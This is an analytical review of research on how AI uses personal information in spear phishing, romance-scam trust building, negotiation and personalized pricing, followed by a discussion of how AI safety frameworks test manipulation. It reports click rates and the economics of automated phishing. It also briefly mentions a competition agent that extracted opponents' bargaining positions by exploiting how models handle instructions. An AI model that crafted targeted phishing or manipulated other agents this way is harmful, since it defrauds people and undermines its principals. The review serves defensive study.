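A fraudster often has to pass for someone the target would trust, so information about the target should help. Social engineering means tricking people into handing over money, data or access. Phishing is social engineering by message, such as a fake bank email that asks the reader to click on a link. Spear phishing is phishing personalized for one person or a small group. It worked well before language models existed. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites earlier work in which details from a target's social network raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. It is harder to find out whether AI gains more from such details than a human fraudster does.

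### Equal click rates from unequal data

The best-known comparison is by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly at universities, who gave their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked the link.

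| Kind of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly edited | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an individual email from it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, contained little useful information in 8%, and described the wrong person in 4%.

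Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI now performs on par with human experts. But the experts wrote one email for their whole group, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects that would suit almost any student. They knew roughly who they were writing to, while the AI had a file on each person. Given this difference, equal click rates can't show that the AI used information as well as the experts did. Taken at face value, they suggest that it needed much more information to get the same result.

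The groups are too small to take these percentages at face value, though. The link was clicked by 13 of the 24 people who got the experts' emails and 14 of the 26 who got the AI's, so the true difference could be nearly 28 points in either direction. An error may also have helped the experts. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link mistakenly extended over the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

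The experiment can't measure the AI's gain from information either, because no group received a general email written by the AI. The spam email is a poor substitute because it advertised a $320 workshop, while the experts offered a chance to do research. Some of the rise in the click rate from 12% to 54% may come from the better offer. There is some evidence that the AI's research on its targets had an effect, although it didn't produce more clicks than the experts' one well-chosen invitation. About 40% of the people in the AI groups who explained their reaction said that personalization had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

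### What cheap research is worth

The experiment is more informative about the time and money required. Heiding and colleagues spent about 23 minutes per person researching four people by hand, and another 10 minutes writing each email. The AI did both for about four cents.

They turned this into an estimate of a fraudster's profit:

*profit per hour = emails per hour × (click rate × share of clicks that pay × payoff − cost per email) − hourly wage given up*

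In their middle scenario, 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, and each payment is worth $136. An expert's email therefore brings in an average of 0.542 × 0.0235 × $136, or $1.73. At 30 minutes per email, the expert earns about $3.44 an hour after costs. That is $2 less than the average Russian wage of $5.47, which the researchers used as the hourly wage of a fraudster in a low-wage country. An AI email brings in almost the same amount, $1.72, but costs five cents and takes one minute of human time. At 60 emails an hour, a fraudster using AI earns about $100 an hour after costs, or $95 more than the wage.

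The fraudster also has to build the AI system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. At a profit of about $1.58 per target, the fraudster breaks even after roughly 10,200 targets. That number falls to about 2,900 if 7.9% of clicks lead to a payment, and rises to about 54,000 if only 0.6% do.

However, the calculation combines the click rate of a shared email with the cost of writing individual ones. The experts didn't spend 30 minutes on each recipient. Spending 30 minutes on one email for all 24 people would give them a profit of about $77 an hour by the same formula, not far behind the AI's $95. Heiding and colleagues point out that a shared email works this well only when the recipients have something in common. The AI's advantage would be much larger with thousands of people who have little in common.

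The other inputs are rough too. The share of clicks that make money is a figure from legitimate online marketing, and the formula leaves out the work of turning a click into money. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. Researching a target used to take a person half an hour, and now AI can do it for a few cents. That would make spear phishing more common even if AI were somewhat worse at it than people.

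### The same web pages for a person and an AI

A much larger trial suggests that AI was worse at it. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. The team found public information online about 4,010 of the employees. For most of these people, AI models read up to five web pages, compiled a profile and wrote a personalized email. For 100 others chosen at random, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing did the same job from the same kind of pages, with five minutes to read and two to write. Another 600 received a general email written by either a person or AI.

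These groups provide all four scores needed to compare the gains. The figures below cover only emails delivered to employees with public information.

| Writer | General email | Personalized email | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 3.6 points |
| Person | 4.9% (14 of 283) | 24.2% (24 of 99) | 19.3 points |

The human gain was 15.7 points larger (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 25 points). This is the opposite of what the GPT-4 debates suggested, and the evidence for it is stronger.

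It also makes the AI's result look less dramatic than in the paper's summary, where AI personalization almost tripled the click rate. That comparison includes thousands of employees with no public information, who received only general emails and clicked on them less often. Among employees with public information, the AI's personalized emails did about one and a half times as well as its general one. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by the institute behind the study, gives a figure of 2.4 times, but in the paper that figure compares the human writer's personalized emails with the AI's, and the human's did better.

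The gains in the table are only approximate, because some of each gain may come from a change of topic or writer between the general and personalized emails. The human general email was a password-reset template from earlier training. The AI one was a survey invitation written by GPT-4o, while smaller models wrote the AI's personalized emails. The comparison between 24.2% and 10.4% doesn't depend on these baselines, and the person and the AI had essentially the same information in that comparison.

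The result depends on who represented each side. The human score comes from one specialist, and an ordinary criminal might do much worse. The AI score comes from models small enough to run on a single graphics card, which the researchers chose partly to protect employees' privacy. In a small side test, ChatGPT produced better profiles. Czybik and colleagues treat the human score as an upper bound for more advanced models, but a better model could beat one researcher who had two minutes to write each email. The result is good evidence that small models missed much of the available benefit, though current frontier models may miss much less.

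An earlier trial, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), tested AI-written and human-written emails on about 9,000 employees of another university. Czybik and colleagues summarise it as showing that AI matched humans, but also note that the emails weren't personalized for individuals. The trial therefore measured skill at writing phishing emails in general, and wouldn't have revealed a small advantage in using information about the target.

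Even the small models were cheaper per click than the researcher. The researcher needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for 100 emails, while the AI took about 45 seconds per email and cost three cents for each. At the Russian wage from the earlier calculation, the researcher's time would cost about $2.63 per click, compared with 29 cents for the AI. A criminal with thousands of addresses would choose the AI, although it used the information less well, but one trying to get into the accounts of a hundred particular executives would do better with the person.

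### When more detail helps

Czybik and colleagues found that personalized AI emails worked least well on the employees with the longest AI-written profiles, the opposite of what we would expect if AI used the information well. They divided employees into three groups by profile length. People with short and medium profiles clicked on 12.7% and 12.1% of the personalized emails, but those with long profiles clicked on only 6.3%. Almost as many people in that group, 5.6%, clicked on the general AI email.

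The researchers suggest that when the models had a lot of material, they wrote vaguer emails that strayed from the profile. Their measurements support this only weakly. A typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one, a difference that seems too small to halve the click rate. People with long public profiles may also click less because they are more used to unsolicited invitations. They clicked slightly less on the general AI email as well, though only 18 people across all three groups clicked on it.

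In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by varying how much the AI knew about the same person. They asked 180 American workers for facts about their jobs, and GPT-4o wrote eight phishing emails for each worker. The workers, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, said how convincing each one was and what they would do with it.

| What the AI knew | Would click |
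|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 36.3% |
| Also a colleague's name and a shared project | 43.0% |

The AI gained 11 points, most clearly from the last step. No human writer took part, so a person might have gained more or less from the same facts. The workers also supplied the facts themselves, and a stranger might struggle to learn about a shared project. Nobody's account was at risk, so the percentages aren't a guide to what people do with a real inbox, but the rise from the first row to the last is still informative.

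The workers' explanations show how personalization fails. About a third of their comments on personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One email asked a worker to bring lesson plans, which the worker never used. Other emails had accurate details but didn't fit the office's habits, for example because they included a link that a real colleague would have shared on Microsoft Teams. A fraudster couldn't learn such habits from a job title, but would know them after reading the company's internal messages.

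Among workers who wouldn't click, more detail also lowered the share who would report the email from 37% to 28% and raised the share who would simply delete it from 14% to 20%. If people behave the same way at work, a security team would hear about fewer of the most personalized attacks.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues studied the posts of 200 Instagram users and concluded that 10 to 15 posts from a person are enough for a fraudster, because each post after about the tenth adds little variety. However, they measured the variety of words and names, which may not be what makes an email effective. The details that matter most, such as a bereavement, may appear in only one post out of a hundred. The emails also typically contained only one or two true details, and the rest were invented, although profiles contained an average of eight or nine names of people, places and organisations.

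The 18,000 AI-written emails scored higher for personalization than 4,000 real phishing emails. This is unsurprising, because the AI had each target's posts, while the real emails came from a general phishing collection. A fair test would have given a human fraudster the same posts.

### Trust built over a week

Spear phishing relies on information gathered beforehand, but a romance scammer gathers it by talking to the target, often for weeks, before suggesting a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) simulated the trust-building phase with 22 volunteers. Each volunteer texted two new acquaintances for seven days, without knowing that one was an AI, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human and AI partners had the same instructions and similar invented life stories, and apparently neither started with background information on the volunteer.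 On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers to do what it asked, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more than the human partners (P = 0.007).

About ten volunteers complied with the AI and four with the person, so the difference in compliance is uncertain. Because the same volunteers dealt with both partners, the strength of the evidence depends on how many complied with only one of them. The difference is just significant if all four who complied with the person also complied with the AI (P = 0.03), but not if none of them did (P = 0.18). The partners also recommended different apps, the person a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred the tool.

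The result for trust is firmer, but it may have more to do with the AI's attentiveness than with how well it used information. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. It replied within minutes and restarted conversations that had gone quiet, while the human partners had six hours of training and were chatting with volunteers as part of their regular work. One volunteer called the AI "a very good listener", which suggests that it used what people told it. But it also forgot a volunteer's name and introduced itself a second time, and people accepted its excuses. Testing a version of the AI that remembered nothing from previous days would have shown how much its memory of the volunteers contributed to their trust.

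Real scammers have months of practice and may be better at this than the human partners were. But they usually manage dozens of conversations at once, so they would probably find it even harder to give each one as much attention as the AI does.

### What criminals use AI for

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of whom traffickers had forced into the work. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish their writing, to translate, and to draft replies from the chat history, which was the only one of these uses that drew on information about the target. Nobody described an AI that ran the whole trust-building phase. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models. This could change quickly, since in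 one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust, almost all of it by text.

In March 2026, Microsoft similarly reported that most of the malicious use of AI its security researchers had seen was to produce text, code or media, while people still chose the targets. Some attackers used AI to tailor phishing emails to a target's job title, employer or recent activity, but this was one use among many, alongside translation, fake CVs and cloned voices.

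AI can therefore make fraud more effective without using information about the target any better than people do. A gang using AI to translate its messages needs to know only the target's language, and it can approach people it couldn't have written to before. Sending more emails requires only more addresses. At the click rates in the German trial, 10,000 general AI emails would get about 680 clicks, and 1,000 personalized ones would get about 100.

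Impersonation uses personal information, but mainly about the person being impersonated rather than the target. To clone a finance director's voice, a criminal needs a recording of the director but may know very little about the employee who answers the phone. Microsoft reports that criminals already use cloned voices to impersonate executives, and that North Korean workers have disguised their accents in job interviews. The phishing and romance experiments used only text, so they can't show how much a familiar voice would add. An experiment would have to vary the voice and the caller's knowledge of the target independently to separate their effects.

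Official loss figures don't separate these effects either. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) cites FBI figures showing that more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 or over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. That is about $33,000 each, but the total covers all online fraud, with or without AI. The paper also cites official data showing that reports of high-loss impersonation scams in this age group more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so AI can't explain the whole rise.

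Their own trial shows that AI phishing can work on older people without a profile of them. They sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. The trial included no human-written emails for comparison. The click rate per email was 4.5%, close to the rates for general emails at the German university, although the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and may have been more careful than usual.

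### Can AI recognise the messages people fall for?

The same models can screen incoming mail for phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious 381 emails were, including the AI-written ones that more than half of recipients had clicked on. Claude flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. GPT-4o did far worse. In a smaller test, models caught more phishing when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked only about its purpose.

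The researchers had told Claude to look for fraud, while the recipients were just going through their inboxes, so this doesn't mean that Claude reads emails better than people do. Most people would probably also do better if someone asked them whether each email was fraudulent. In practice the difference still favours the defender, because software can check every email for fraud and nobody can keep that up all day.

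The false-alarm rate is the weak point, because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. Claude flagged none of them, but the true rate could still be as high as 15%. In an office that receives 10,000 emails a day, 20 of them phishing, a filter with Claude's detection rate would catch about 19 of the phishing emails. If it flagged 1% of the legitimate ones, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and five out of six warnings would be wrong. Staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 0.1% would take thousands of legitimate emails.

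The phishing emails in the test were also unusual, since AI had written 301 of the 363. Claude caught only 81% of the everyday phishing emails. It often cited the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, but that clue would be missing if a criminal had taken over a real colleague's account.

Filters already in use can do much worse. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one. Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google on 250 invented romance-scam conversations. The filters flagged only a few, all for the wrong reasons, such as mistaking a friendly joke for harassment. Meta's filter did catch 97.6% of invented tax scams, which contain open threats. In the trust-building phase of a romance scam, each message may be harmless alone, and the evidence is in how the relationship develops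 over days or weeks. These filters examined one message at a time, so their failure doesn't show that a capable model would miss the pattern if it read the whole conversation and knew what to look for.

Heiding and Lermen point out that a genuine invitation and a fraudulent one can have exactly the same wording, in which case no reader, however good, can tell them apart from the text alone. They recommend cryptographic proof of who sent a message, which would protect people no matter how much the fraudster knows about them.

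## Does AI gain more than people from information in a negotiation?

Negotiators usually hide the information the other side most wants, often their reservation price, which is the worst price they would accept. Some experiments have varied what AI negotiators know about each other, and others have put people and AI in the same bargaining game. None seems to have done both, so there is no direct measure of whether AI gains more than people from the same information.

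### What the other side's secrets are worth

Suppose a man is selling a piano. A dealer has offered him $600, so he won't take less. The buyer could get a similar piano from a shop for $1,000, so she won't pay more. At any price in between, both are better off and their gains add up to $400. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle on $800 and gain $200 each. If she finds out about the dealer's offer, she may be able to hold out for $620, which gives her $380 and him $20. The information raises her gain by $180 and lowers his by the same amount, so the total is still $400.

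In this example, each side's reservation price depends on its alternative, which a deadline can change. If the seller moves house on Friday and the dealer can't collect the piano until later, the seller may have to pay $150 for storage. That would make the dealer's offer worth $150 less to him, or $450, so a buyer who learns of the deadline can infer that he might accept a lower price. Information about limits creates value only when the two sides would otherwise have misjudged each other's limits and failed to agree.

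Information about priorities is different. Suppose a café and a bakery are negotiating over delivery time and payment date. The café values early delivery at $80 a week and late payment at $20. The bakery values late delivery at $30 a week and immediate payment at $70. Each values a halfway compromise on either issue at half that amount.

| Agreement | Café's gain | Bakery's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
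| Halfway on both issues | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| Early delivery, immediate payment | $80 | $70 | $150 |
| Early delivery, late payment | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Late delivery, immediate payment | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Both sides do better if each gets its way on the issue it cares about more than if they split the difference on both. They can find that deal only if at least one of them learns what the other wants. The café could also use this knowledge selfishly. If it knows that the bakery would otherwise settle for $50, it can present immediate payment as a painful sacrifice and demand a discount of $19 a week in return. The bakery would then gain $51 and the café $99. An experiment should therefore measure both how much value the negotiators create and how they divide it.

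People often miss such deals. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites an analysis of 32 studies in which negotiators who wanted the same outcome on an issue failed to agree on it about one time in five. One reason is that a negotiator who reveals an interest bears all the risk of being exploited but shares the benefit with the other side.

### Agents that did worse with more information

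*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested how AI agents use information about the other side's limit, or reservation price. Two copies of the same model haggled over cheap groceries, such as a kilogram of rice. Each agent knew its own limit and either the other's limit or only the range it came from, which was $1.20 to $2.10 for the rice seller. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price and sent a message. They had a deal once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price.

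The researchers ran 80 negotiations per model in each condition. The table shows each side's share of the available money when neither agent knew the other's limit, and when only that side knew it.

| Model | Buyer, neither informed | Buyer, only buyer informed | Seller, neither informed | Seller, only seller informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7% | 31.8% | 47.3% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.7% | 35.1% | 45.8% | 28.1% |
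| GPT-5.2 | 49.0% | 36.9% | 51.0% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.0% | 33.4% | 56.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.4% | 34.5% | 59.6% | 41.7% |

Informed agents did worse than uninformed ones in all ten comparisons, by 6 to 21 percentage points. The opponent knew equally little in both conditions, so an informed agent could have done as well as an uninformed one by ignoring the extra information.

An agent that knew only the range tended to open near the end of it that favored its own side. In about two thirds of negotiations, its first offer was beyond anything the other side could accept, which worked like a tough bargaining position. Informed agents made less aggressive first offers and conceded more. A buyer who knows that the seller will take $1.80 should offer slightly more than that and wait, but these agents seem to have settled because they knew a deal was possible.

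This result may depend on the rules of the game. The two ranges never overlapped, so a deal was always possible, and an agent could make an absurd first offer without driving the other side away for good. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng et al., 2024) had found that models' bargaining broadly matched economic theory, which predicts that the informed side will take most of the money.

Knowing the other side's priorities didn't help an agent much either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), AI agents negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, colour, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations, and scores ran from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal deal).

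When only the seller had a list, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's improvement probably isn't. When only the buyer had a list, the buyer gained just 0.016. Giving both agents lists raised their combined score by about 5%, consistent with the café example, but the buyer got all of the increase.

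The agents had understood the lists, and in their written reasoning they often identified the other side's priorities correctly and early. Sellers then used this knowledge mainly to decide what to give away, and they got little in return. The final price depended far more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues also had the agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. Informed agents didn't reach better deals this way, and the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

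Training can fix at least part of the problem, as fine-tuning did in the AISI conversation game. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible as a buyer who knows the seller's limit. With one training method, its share of the available money rose by 34 points when it knew the seller's limit and by 14 points when neither side knew the other's. With another method, the increases were 37 and 10 points. Training therefore raised its gain from the information by 20 to 28 points, although some of that may be because it practised only with the information. Training also made the buyer less honest about its own limit.

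### An AI that hears from both sides

Negotiators risk less by revealing information once they have agreed on a price. A buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch will hide this while negotiating the price, but can admit it afterwards without paying more. Yang and Nyarko applied this idea in an experiment with 344 Americans, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In one group, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the first only if both accepted.

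Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 and added terms such as a payment date or help with transferring the domain. Participants in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who kept their original deals. Older software with the same purpose did much worse. In one study that Yang and Nyarko describe, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient agreement improved it.

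But these two figures measure different things. The older study counted improvements as judged by the negotiators' stated preferences, while the 87% counts proposals that people accepted, and people may accept a harmless extra clause without gaining much from it. It is also unclear how much the confidential interviews contributed. Nearly all the proposals covered payment or closing dates, which any standard contract for a domain sale might include. Most pairs might still have accepted if the model had proposed the same standard terms to everyone without interviewing them. The experiment didn't test this, and it had no human mediator for comparison. It therefore shows that people welcome this kind of help, but not that AI uses confidential information better than a person would.

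### People and AI with the same briefing

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to comparing people and AI on the same data. Groups of three traded coloured chips. Everyone valued green chips at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. A player who valued blue chips at 20 cents could profitably sell them to one who valued them at 90 cents. Everyone could see the others' chips and all past offers.

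The researchers recruited 216 people, paid them according to their gains, and then replayed the same games with AI models given the same information. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the best possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The models made cautious offers that usually left plenty for the other side, while people made offers that looked fairer but were refused more often.

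A purpose-built statistical program reached 74% to 80% across the versions of the game. After each acceptance or refusal, it ruled out the private values that did not fit that response. Its results suggest that people and language models both failed to use some of the useful information in the offers, although the program was playing against copies of itself, whose behaviour it could predict better than a person's.

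People played only with people and each model only with itself, so the experiment can't show who would win a direct negotiation. The researchers also never varied what players knew about one another, so similar totals could come from similar skill and similar use of information, or from differences in the two that cancelled out. The models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

### Agents that bargain for other people

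*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest competition of this kind, run by an MIT-led team. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Every entry negotiated with every other, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, while those with more dominant instructions got more for themselves in the deals they reached. The team didn't vary what the agents knew about the other side.

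The best overall entry instructed its agent to prepare thoroughly, including by considering the other side's likely priorities. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. Better use of the available information could explain this performance, but the preparation also covered the agent's own goals and limits, and the competition can't show how much each kind of preparation helped. In a separate part, 259 people had negotiated against the agents 1,550 times, but the team was still collecting data when it published these results.

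In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic ran a smaller market with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them without further instructions. In the market whose deals counted, the agents agreed on 186 trades worth just over $4,000. In two parallel markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

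People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as people represented by Opus did, and of the 28 people who were represented once by each model, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Both models worked from the same interviews, so Opus's lead didn't come from having more data. But no agent bargained without an interview, so the lead could come from better bargaining skill, a larger gain from the interview, or both.

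Some people may give up better deals to keep control. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared AI that advised a human negotiator, AI that criticised the person's proposed moves and AI that negotiated for the person. According to Yang and Nyarko's summary, participants preferred the adviser but did better when the AI negotiated for them.

### Reading the other side without giving yourself away

A negotiator who isn't told the other side's priorities can try to infer them. In the car negotiations, agents without a list of these priorities still identified them more often than they would have by chance. It is unclear whether agents do this better than people. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2024 test in which models were worse than people at tracking a negotiating partner's beliefs and intentions, but those models are now old. *TERMS Bench* gave 13 AI agents a simulated opponent with hidden traits. Leading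 models closed nearly every deal, but differed in how well they used the opponent's cues and how accurate their beliefs were. The AISI game suggests that recent models are slightly better than people at inferring hidden facts from a conversation, but it didn't involve bargaining.

An agent can also lose by revealing too much. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with small OpenAI models in price negotiations. Models acting as sellers often revealed the lowest price they would accept early in the negotiation, despite instructions not to. Human pairs settled at about $230,000, the middle of the possible range. Two of the models drifted towards $225,000, the seller's minimum, even when they were the seller.

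Other agents can deliberately extract information from an AI negotiator. The entry that claimed the most value in the MIT-led competition got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions by exploiting a weakness in how AI models handle instructions. Its opponents rated it among the worst 4% of entries to deal with. A person would probably have ignored the trick, so companies that replace human negotiators with AI take on a new risk.

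An agent may reveal its limit through its offers, even if it never states it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of an agent buying health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. If the agent offers $2,400, $2,700, $2,850 and then $2,925, each increase is half the previous one, so an insurer can work out that the offers are approaching $3,000. Human negotiators have such habits too, but an insurer that dealt with thousands of copies of one agent could learn its habits much more precisely. Adding randomness to the offers cut the accuracy of guesses about the limit by 43% to 50%, and the agents still reached a deal in about 90% of negotiations.

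### An experiment that would settle it

To compare how much skilled people and AI gain from knowing an opponent's secrets, researchers would need both to negotiate with the same kind of opponent. The opponents should be people who earn more if they get a better deal and don't know whether they face a person or an AI. All negotiators would get the same instructions and the same amount of time, and a random half would also get a short, accurate briefing on the opponent's secrets.

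An experiment should use separate briefings on the counterpart's reservation price and on their priorities, because knowing the price mainly helps a negotiator claim more of the value in a deal, while knowing the priorities can also help create value. As a control, some negotiators should get a briefing about someone other than their counterpart.

Such an experiment is affordable. If the share of the money a negotiator wins has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 200 negotiations in each of the four main groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the AI's gain and the human gain. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many.

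### Personalized pricing

A shop that sets a different price for each customer is also bargaining, but it makes the only offer and holds most of the data. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested such pricing with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website that charged businesses $99 a month. They first offered new customers random prices and used the responses to model how much different kinds of businesses would pay. They then tested the model's recommended prices on other new customers.

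The model predicted that the best single price, $327, would raise profit by 55% over the old price of $99. Personalized prices would raise it by another 19%, for a total increase of 86%. A company that compared personalized prices only with its old price would credit personalization with the whole 86%, even though most of the improvement came from learning that $99 was too low for nearly everybody.

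More than 60% of customers, who tended to be smaller businesses, would be better off with personalized prices than with a uniform $327. Customers as a whole would still lose, because those willing to pay the most would lose more than the others would gain. Limiting the data wouldn't reliably help customers as a group, who did even worse in some simulations when the company could use fewer kinds of data.

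Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* describes similar results from a model of ride-hailing. Personalized prices raised the platform's profits by about 8% and cut passengers' total benefit by 2% to 3%, although 62.5% of passengers gained. Neither study compared the software with human price-setters who had the same data. People also adjust prices to the customer when they bargain face to face, sometimes crudely. Dubé and Misra cite research showing that sports card dealers used customers' minority status to guess how much they would pay.

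It is hard to tell how common personalized pricing is. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published early findings from a staff study of companies that supply pricing tools. The findings were based on documents from six firms, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The tools can use a shopper's location, purchases and browsing to choose prices, discounts or the order of search results. For example, a pharmacy might withhold a discount from regular customers who would buy anyway, or a shop might show new parents more expensive baby thermometers first.

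Those examples are hypothetical, and some of the firms denied that they had designed their tools to set individual prices. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went further in its press release, saying that retailers "frequently" used personal information to set prices. Commissioner Ferguson dissented from the publication, calling it rushed, and pointed out that the staff had not yet established the effect on prices. The findings are good evidence that companies can buy such tools, but not that shoppers pay more because of them.

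Disclosure laws cover some of these practices. Since 2022, EU rules have required online sellers to tell consumers when they have personalized a price through automated decision-making. A similar New York law, enforced since November 2025, requires sellers to state beside the price that an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. Neither law requires sellers to reveal what they inferred about the customer or what other people pay, so a customer who sees the notice can't tell whether the price is a discount or a surcharge. In ZipRecruiter's second test, for example, most personalized prices were below the best uniform price.

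## Should threat models track the use of information as well as skill?

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. These frameworks are among the most important threat models in practice, because the companies have promised to act if they find that a model has one of those abilities. Most frameworks cover influence over people only briefly, and the best-documented tests of that influence seem to give the model no data about the person it is trying to influence.

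### What the frameworks measure

The beta version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and AI autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April, replaced these with three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework therefore no longer requires any persuasion test.

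Fortune (2025) reported that the update as a whole split safety experts. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critic objected to dropping persuasion entirely. The critic also thought that defending only against threats one can describe in detail is doomed to fail, especially for AI that acts on its own.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which Google calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to add severe harm compared with a world without generative AI.

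Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested the model against this threshold. In an online study of 610 people, some talked to a Gemini model that had instructions to persuade them of a position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards that argued for or against the same position. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor did, and it remained far below the level that would prompt a closer assessment.

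*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence their views on public policies, investments and food supplements. It did best on investments and worst on supplements. In the policy conversations, telling the model to use manipulative techniques raised the share of its replies that contained them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but didn't make it significantly more successful. A test that only counted manipulative replies would therefore have been a poor guide to the model's influence, and counting the personal details in its replies could be just as misleading.

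Neither description mentions giving the model any information about the participants, so it apparently had to learn about them by talking to them. The tests also had no human persuaders. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques to future work. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says Google DeepMind will next study audio, video, images and agentic capabilities (a model's ability to carry out tasks with tools). An agent that could look participants up would bring information about them into the tests, but King doesn't say whether the company plans this. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation.

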